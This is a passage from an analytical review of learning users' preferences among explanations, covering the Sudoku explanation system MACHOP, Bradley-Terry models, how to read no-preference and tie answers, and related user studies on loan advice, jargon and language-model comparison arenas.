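Choosing the smallest explanation is a weak baseline because it counts a constraint as no harder to follow than a fact. The hand-set weights of 1 per fact and 60 per constraint need no training and favour explanations with few constraints. If most Sudoku players share that preference, these weights might have done as well as MACHOP.

For the same reason, the study doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning each participant's own preferences. Foschini and colleagues could have tested this by fitting one set of weights to everybody's answers, or by giving each participant explanations based on someone else's weights. If participants had liked the resulting explanations just as much, it would have been enough to learn the preferences of Sudoku players in general, and new users could have skipped the training.

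The evaluation may also count the same preference many times. The grid always advances by the smallest explanation, whatever the participant picks. If the search covers every unexplained cell and the learned weights favour an explanation based on a nearly full block, the program may offer that explanation step after step until the grid advances to the cell it explains. A participant who likes it could then pick it ten times in a row. The 56 answers are therefore not independent tests of the weights, and the paper doesn't report how many different explanations each participant saw.

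All the human evidence comes from Sudoku, which has three kinds of constraint and a familiar layout. Logic-grid puzzles, where simulated regret was more than twice as high, have written clues that differ in difficulty even when they count as the same feature. Preferences can also change between situations within one domain. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), participants read explanations of decisions by software agents that reason from beliefs, desires and intentions. In two scenarios they preferred short contrastive explanations, which explain why the agent did one thing rather than another, and in the other two they preferred full explanations. A single set of weights could represent both preferences only if the features captured whatever differed between the scenarios.

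### Personal weights for loan advice

The closest parallel with real people is a study of counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have to change for a decision to go the other way. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income or a smaller loan would have led to approval. The study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model for each participant, with no option to report indifference.

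Their standard measure of cost divides the change in each of five features, such as income and credit score, by that feature's range, then adds up the results. This gives every feature the same weight, much as the smallest explanation does in Sudoku. The researchers first tested their own weights with 20 crowd workers. When these weights and the standard measure ranked the options differently, participants agreed with the ranking from the researchers' weights only 36% of the time.

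In the main study, 41 people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they made 25 choices between two ways of getting a rejected loan approved, and the researchers used these choices to fit each person's weights. In the second, participants chose from 15 new pairs, each containing a personalised option, which scored best under their own weights, and an option that scored better by the standard measure. They picked the personalised option 80.2% of the time, and only two participants picked it in fewer than half of the pairs.

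This is close to MACHOP's 85% of clear choices, with half as many training queries but fewer than half as many features. The loan study also gives slightly stronger evidence that individual weights matter. In the first interview, Choudhury and colleagues used shared weights based on feature rankings from the pilot, and most participants agreed with these in only 40% to 60% of pairs. But shared weights fitted to all the choices might have done better, and the study didn't include them.

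The interviews also revealed a limit of weighted sums. Many participants rejected any option that changed a feature by more than a certain amount, whatever its other advantages. One participant would not consider a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. A Sudoku player might similarly reject any explanation with more than three constraints. The researchers therefore proposed a model that first removes unacceptable options and then compares the rest by weighted sum.

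They report that this model was 84.4% accurate, but this means 27 correct predictions out of 32. Even if the 32 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also developed the model from the same interviews, and they acknowledge that it may be overfitted. The 80.2% figure is better evidence because it comes from 615 choices made after the weights were fixed.

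### Ranking explanations for a whole population

Bradley-Terry can also rank types of explanation across many people, without estimating anything about individuals. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) did this for explanations of what distinguishes two groups of photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings. Each explanation was a list of seven concepts. The lists came from human raters, from GPT-4, a now outdated language model, and from ECII, a program that searches for concepts by logical rules.

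The analysis covered 265 crowd workers, who each judged 15 of the 45 pairs of photo groups. For each pair, they compared every two of the three lists and had to pick the one that better described the difference. These are the totals:

| Comparison | Choices | Share for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human over ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% |
| Human over GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% |

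The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each pair of photo groups, with ECII's strength fixed at zero. On average, the human lists had a strength of 1.77 and GPT-4's had 0.72. For eight of the 45 pairs, however, more people chose GPT-4's list than the human one.

This kind of ranking is useful for deciding which explanation to show everyone, but it can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. When the photographs showed bridges and auditoriums, the human list and GPT-4's list received 45 votes each. Perhaps nobody saw much difference, or perhaps half of the participants strongly preferred one list and half the other. A no-preference option would help because only indifferent participants would choose it. Personal weights could improve the explanations for nearly everyone if the votes came from disagreement, but would help little if they came from indifference.

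Barua and colleagues asked participants to look at photographs and judge how well each list described them, which is a narrower question than which explanation they liked. The Sudoku explanations all prove their conclusion, so users' choices between them depend much more on taste and on how easy each explanation seems to follow.

### Do people understand the explanations they prefer?

An explanation can seem easier to follow than it is. Foschini and colleagues recorded which explanation participants picked, but not whether they could reproduce the reasoning or solved later puzzles faster. Other researchers have measured both people's opinions of an explanation and their understanding of it, mostly using ratings rather than pairwise choices. Opinions matched understanding in some experiments but not in others.

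*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026) reports close agreement. The 122 participants first wrote about four everyday offers, such as a phone plan, and a program identified which kinds of information each person emphasised. The participants then read recommendations for leisure activities, each with the same six sentences of explanation in one of four orders, and answered two questions about each from memory.

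| Basis for the sentence order | Correct answers | Felt they understood | Found the order natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 27.9% |
| The average of all other profiles | 63.9% | 34.4% | 36.1% |
| A language model using the participant's profile | 73.0% | 44.3% | 37.7% |

The order based on a person's own profile performed best in all three columns. The experiment also tested orders based on another person's profile and on an average profile, two comparisons that the Sudoku study lacks, and both did clearly worse. A gain of 20 percentage points from reordering six sentences is surprisingly large, so it needs replication. Munduku had no condition based on stated preferences, so the result can't show whether asking people what they prefer would have worked as well.

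In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits in ten practice cases and then, without help, in ten test cases. During practice, one group received useful explanations, another received explanations with no new information, and a third received none. The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller test errors than the group with uninformative ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied. Compared with the group that received no explanations, the group with useful explanations did not make significantly smaller test errors, but it earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses.

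Technical language can have a similar effect. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, adding jargon to circular explanations raised average satisfaction from 2.8 to 3.5 without making them easier to understand. When jargon replaced plain words, satisfaction rose even though the explanations became harder to understand. Readers seemed to assume the unfamiliar terms filled a gap in the argument. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying.

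Empty explanations of this kind can't arise in the puzzle system, because the solver checks that every explanation proves the new fact. But users may still prefer explanations that teach them little. Any beginner can follow explanation A, but the technique in explanation B also works when no block is nearly full. Someone who always chooses A may follow every step and still get stuck on a harder puzzle. This matters less for a person checking a staff roster, who wants to follow the reasoning quickly, than for a Sudoku learner who wants to manage without the program.

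Ratings by language models are no safer as a substitute for testing learners. In exploratory analyses, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations rated highly by language models helped people no more than learning by themselves. Brief expert explanations did help people who had started out stronger. The language models had not rated long, elaborate explanations lower.

People also become more critical once they have to use what they've read. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), which studied explanations of recommendations for groups, participants rated their own understanding lower after completing six tasks that tested it. The explanations improved neither their test results nor their ratings. Cruz and Lombrozo found that asking people to write their own explanation made them less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon. A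 Sudoku program could therefore hide the new digit, ask the user to work it out from each set of highlighted cells, and only then ask which set was easier. Each query would take longer, but the program would also record the user's time and errors with both explanations, so it could check whether stated preferences match performance.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of personalising to preference alone. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city, using advice that was wrong about 30% of the time. Each piece of advice came with an explanation in the form of a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree, and flaws in the explanation revealed when the advice was wrong. In a first study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular and led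 people to accept wrong advice less often than highlighted images did. However, there was no sign that individuals performed best with the type they preferred.

In a second study, with 60 people, one version of the program chose explanations based only on the participant's feedback. Another balanced that feedback against performance, and gave performance more weight when it predicted a mistake. People accepted significantly more wrong advice and took longer routes with the version that followed only their preferences. They gave that version better feedback during the drive, but afterwards they tended to say the balanced version had suited their preferences better. Silva and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about reaching their destination than about getting the type of explanation they had asked for.

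## What a no-preference answer means

In the exponential model, the chance of a no-preference answer depends only on |d|, the size of the utility difference. Real users may also give that answer when they find two explanations hard to compare because each is better on different features, when they haven't looked closely, or when they think both are bad.

| Reason | What makes it more likely | Can the exponential model represent it? |
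|---|---|---|
| Equally good | A small utility difference | Yes |
| Hard to compare | Large advantages on both sides | No, because only the net difference counts |
| Not looking closely | Haste or fatigue, whatever the pair | No, because the predicted rate falls to zero at wide gaps |
| Both bad | High costs for both explanations | No, because any cost they share cancels in d |

To represent inattention, a modeller could add a fixed probability λ that the user presses the button without looking:

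P(no preference) = λ + (1 − λ) · exp(−β|d|).

With β = 1, the original model predicts a no-preference answer on 0.7% of pairs with a gap of 5. A user who gives that answer on 10% of such pairs is probably not reading them. MACHOP excludes dominated pairs because their answers are predictable, but a few of them would make good attention checks for the same reason.

Response times are another way to check whether a no-preference answer reflects indifference or haste. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a site where visitors compared answers from two anonymous language models. The site counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This check and some further filtering left 1,291 of 1,685 votes, including 159 ties and 129 votes for "both are bad". A Sudoku study could compare the no-preference rates of fast and slow responses to see whether haste produces ties.

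People often report that both answers are bad when they have that option. Of the votes on language models analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. Many studies merge these responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared multilingual answers, annotators were instructed to choose "both are equal" only if they couldn't analyse the answers or both were garbage. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has a separate button for each response but counts either one as half a win for each side.

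Merging "both are bad" with other no-preference answers loses evidence that a choice between two explanations can't provide. If both explanations use three distant constraints, they don't differ on that feature, so choosing between them can't change its weight. A "both are bad" answer would suggest that the user dislikes something the two explanations share.

### The same gap with and without a trade-off

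Suppose a user's true weights are 1 per fact and 2.5 per constraint, and a lower total is better. Explanation A, with eight facts and one constraint, totals 10.5. Explanation B, with four facts and three constraints, totals 11.5, as does a copy of A with one redundant fact added. Both alternatives are worse than A by 1, so with α = β = 1 the model predicts the same probabilities for both comparisons: 37% for no preference, 46% for A and 17% for the alternative.

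This seems unlikely. Anyone who notices the extra fact in the padded copy can see that it adds nothing, but choosing between A and B requires weighing four facts against two constraints. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) builds a theory of choice on this distinction. In that theory, for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare if they have similar features, and easiest if one dominates the other.

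A modeller could include this by multiplying |d| by the share of the feature differences that doesn't cancel. For the padded copy the share is 1. For A and B, the extra facts count 4 against one explanation and the extra constraints count 5 against the other, so the net difference of 1 is a ninth of the total. The predicted no-preference rate for A and B would be exp(−1/9), or 89%, against 37% for the padded copy. Nobody has fitted this formula to people's answers. The effect could also go the other way, because a user who overlooks one highlighted cell will see the padded copy as identical to A and report no preference.

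Adding noise to difficult pairs in a threshold model doesn't account for users who answer "no preference" because they can't decide. Those users would give that answer more often on difficult pairs, but the added noise can make it less common. In the Glenn-David model with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1.01, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1.81 to 4 lowers the no-preference rate from 37% to 19%. The noisier impressions fall outside the threshold more often, so the model predicts more clear choices, many of them wrong.

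An experimenter could test for incomparability with a series of explanations: A, then A with one, two and three redundant facts. Suppose a user clearly prefers each version to the next, but reports no preference between B and any of the first three. If the user's threshold is fixed, the clear preferences between versions imply that it is smaller than the weight of one fact. At most two neighbouring versions can then be within the threshold of B, so a fixed threshold cannot explain all three ties. Real answers are noisy, so the experimenter would need several such series per user.

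Larger data sets allow a less direct test, which checks whether the similarity between two options predicts answers after accounting for their strength. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) sets up this test of the Choice Axiom with about 1.8 million votes on 129 language models. It records whether two models are versions of each other, differ in size, share only a developer or are unrelated, and measures how alike their answers are in wording, meaning and style. For explanations, the features already provide a measure of similarity.

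Repeating questions would help separate stable judgements from careless ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared 75 pairs of language-model responses twice. They picked the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. A Sudoku player who gives the same no-preference answer a week later probably means it, although this wouldn't show whether the explanations are equal or incomparable.

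### Separate buttons for "equal" and "I don't know"

The simplest way to learn the reason for a no-preference answer is to offer more than one button for it. Ou, Mayer and colleagues did this in an experiment that they wrote up in 2022 and published in October 2026 as *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. A program proposed text summaries or colour settings for photographs, and participants' feedback guided its next proposals. Each person worked on three articles or three photographs, with up to 20 rounds for each.

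The experiment compared six interfaces, with 30 people per interface for each kind of task. One interface asked for a rating of a single option, and another for a choice between two options, with indifference allowed. The other four showed longer lists and asked for separate ratings, a ranking without ties, a ranking with ties, or a ranking with ties in which users could also show how far apart the options were. All six had an "I don't know" control. The researchers kept 360 of 635 participants after checks that included a minimum time per round.

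People answered "I don't know" more often when the ranking interface didn't allow ties. For summaries, the fitted model implies they did so about six times as often. For photographs, it was about twice as often, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some people therefore seem to substitute one answer for the other, so a single no-preference button probably collects both ties and "I don't know" answers.

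People also reported more ties when ranking lists than when comparing pairs. Ranking with distances produced about four times as many tied pairs as the pairwise interface for summaries and about 15 times as many for photographs. But these are raw counts, and a list of four options contains six pairs, so much of the difference may come from the larger number of pairs.

Ou and colleagues recommend pairwise questions when quick decisions matter, and a ranking with distances when the system can ask only a few questions. In both cases, they advise letting users express indifference and incomplete preferences separately. That advice is sensible, but the case for the ranking is weaker. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. The paper describes the ranking as better on both tasks, but the program's learned utility favoured it for photographs, while the coefficient for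 summaries has the opposite sign.

For Sudoku, a list of four marked-up grids would also take much longer to read than a pair. A quicker option is to keep the pairwise question and ask for the reason only after a no-preference answer. Ou and colleagues did not investigate why their participants were indifferent or undecided, so even their two buttons only partly separate the four reasons.

### Personal thresholds

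Some people report ties more readily than others. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found tie rates from 0% to 25.7% across annotators. Annotators who reported more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but people with unusual tastes might also see fewer differences than others do.

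The Sudoku players also varied in how often they reported no preference. After 50 queries with MACHOP, they did so in 14.3% of 56 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 percentage points. If they all had the same rate and each answer were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of only 4.7 points. Using one value of β for all users is therefore probably wrong, although repeated explanations within the test could also widen the spread.

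*Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* models indifference with a threshold specific to each user. It extends robust ordinal regression, which keeps every utility function consistent with the user's answers instead of settling on one. A clear choice or a tie rules out some of these functions, and therefore some of the options that might be the user's favourite. The method compares pairs until one option remains, choosing them with heuristics meant to keep the number of questions low.

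A personal threshold corrects for how readily someone reports ties, but the model still predicts ties from the utility difference alone. If a user reports no preference mainly when two explanations involve a trade-off, a wider threshold will fit those pairs better and pairs of nearly identical explanations worse.

### Response time and attention

A program can also look for signs of a close choice without asking another question. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 30 students choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The contracts differed in six features, such as monthly fee and data allowance. Each student made 30 forced choices, and the researchers excluded all dominated pairs.

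The model combines Bradley-Terry choices with an assumption about time. In its most successful version, the time for a choice has an exponential distribution with mean

exp(k₀ − k₁|d|),

where k₀ sets the user's usual speed and k₁ measures how strongly a larger gap shortens the decision. A similar formula links the time spent looking at each feature to the difference in value on that feature. With both kinds of timing data, the model predicted 81.8% of held-out choices, an improvement of 11.2% over comparisons alone. Not every version helped. One that used response time alone, with a Poisson distribution, did slightly worse than the comparison-only model.

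Jiang and colleagues also report that response times fell as the estimated utility gap grew. The model had already used those times to estimate the gaps, which weakens this evidence. The attention data are hard to interpret because the researchers take long looks at the monthly fee as a sign that it is important, but in their formula, a long look at a feature implies that the two contracts differ little in value on that feature.

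Very short or very long response times would be the most useful for interpreting no-preference answers. Two seconds is too short to compare two different grids carefully, but it might be enough to see that two grids are nearly identical. A slow answer is ambiguous, because people may hesitate over a close choice or a difficult trade-off. The formula above can't separate these cases because it makes response time depend only on |d|, and the exponential model does the same for the probability of indifference. Comparing response times for A against B with those for A against its padded copy would test both assumptions.

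### Draws between language models

The largest collections of no-preference answers come from sites where people compare language models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three data sets with about 160,000 comparisons in total, of which 30% to 40% were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. When the researchers skipped those updates, the ratings predicted later outcomes, including draws, 0.5% to 3% more accurately on average, depending on the rating system. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 combinations of system and data set. Randomly skipping the same number of updates had almost no effect.

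A language model scored 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for queries that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely for those that scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two competing models' ratings had little effect, except that the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps had 4% to 11% fewer draws.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from similar data. Among pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for the most evenly matched pairs. Tie rates tended to be lower when the margin of victory was larger (correlation −0.575).

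The two results are compatible. Averaging over hundreds of queries removes the differences between queries and reveals the effect of the models' strengths. In a single comparison, the query matters more. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, so the utility difference between their answers is close to zero even though the models' ratings are far apart. Tang and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to infer equal ratings from draws, but they don't show that draws are unrelated to the utility difference between the two answers.

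The explanation system avoids part of this problem because it calculates d from the two explanations on the screen. But the state of the puzzle could have the same effect as an easy query, because a user may not care which explanation the program shows when a cell's value is obvious. Constant weights can't represent this, since an extra fact adds the same penalty in every state. Comparing no-preference rates for easy and hard cells with similar feature differences would show whether obvious cells have this effect.

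### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong

The clear choices may also break the model's assumptions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood then finds the Bradley-Terry model with the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's choice probabilities approximate the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so a different selection of pairs can give a different result.

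For a weighted sum with α = 1, the fitted weights satisfy

Σ s · (p − 1/(1 + exp(−w·Δ))) · Δ = 0,

where the sum covers all pairs, s is a pair's share of the data, p is the true chance that the user picks the first explanation, and Δ treats the first as the chosen one. The errors in the predicted probabilities don't have to disappear. They only have to balance for each feature.

Suppose a user finds each additional constraint harder than the last. The first adds 0.5 to an explanation's difficulty, the second adds 1.5 and the third adds 2.5, while every fact adds 0.5. If the program shows only pairs where one explanation has one constraint and the other has two, but they are otherwise the same, it learns a constraint weight of 1.5. If the explanations have two and three constraints instead, it learns 2.5. With an equal mix of both kinds of pair, the user picks the explanation with fewer constraints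 87.1% of the time on average, and the fitted weight is ln(0.871/0.129), or 1.91.

No single weight is right for this user. Four more facts add 2 to the cost, so the user would accept them to avoid a third constraint but not a second. With a weight of 1.91, the program is right about the second constraint but wrong about the third. It would choose four facts and three constraints, at a true cost of 6.5, over eight facts and two constraints, at a true cost of 6. The relative regret is only 8%.

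Changes in skill can do more harm. Suppose a beginner picks A over B in 90% of clear choices, but after learning B's technique picks A in only 30%. If the data contain equal numbers of early and late choices, A wins 60% overall, and the fitted model gives A a utility advantage of 0.41 although the user now prefers B. Treating preferences as fixed may be reasonable within an hour, but over several weeks a program should give recent answers more weight, even though this makes its estimates noisier.

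These results apply to a complete maximum likelihood fit. The perceptron used for Sudoku doesn't minimise the same loss, so its weights may not converge to the closest Bradley-Terry model. The weights still depend on which pairs the program shows.

### Can a wrong response model still give good weights?

The simple model may still be adequate, because the program only has to choose good explanations, not predict every answer. Two results offer some support for this. The perceptron's regret bound doesn't depend on a particular response formula, and Guo and Sanner's program learned well from users who didn't match its threshold model, although those users rarely reported ties.

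Learned scores can improve while predictions stay poor. Pukdee and colleagues generated choices that no Bradley-Terry model could fit, but designed them so that the closest such model had the intended scores. As the number of comparisons increased from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the choices did follow Bradley-Terry. The experiment confirms that the fit converges to the closest model, but it can't show that this model is good enough for real users.

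How much the meaning of a tie matters depends on how the program handles ties. If it discards them, each pair's share of the data shrinks according to how often the user declines to choose. In the example with increasingly difficult constraints, if the user reports no preference on half of the pairs with two or three constraints and on none of the others, discarding the ties lowers the fitted weight slightly, from 1.91 to 1.76.

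A program that treats ties as evidence of equal utility can greatly underestimate a preference when the user reports ties because the choice is hard. Suppose the true utility gap between A and B is 1, but the user reports no preference 89% of the time because the trade-off is difficult. If the clear choices still follow Bradley-Terry, discarding the ties gives an estimate of 1 after enough answers. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives about 0.1, which wrongly implies that the user barely cares about the difference.

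Discarding no-preference answers is the safer default until researchers know why users give them. Foschini and colleagues suggest that using these answers could speed up learning, but their simulated users can't test this fairly because they give them based only on the difference in utility between the explanations. A harder test, without new participants, would simulate users who also give no-preference answers when the trade-off is difficult, when they aren't paying attention or when both explanations are bad.
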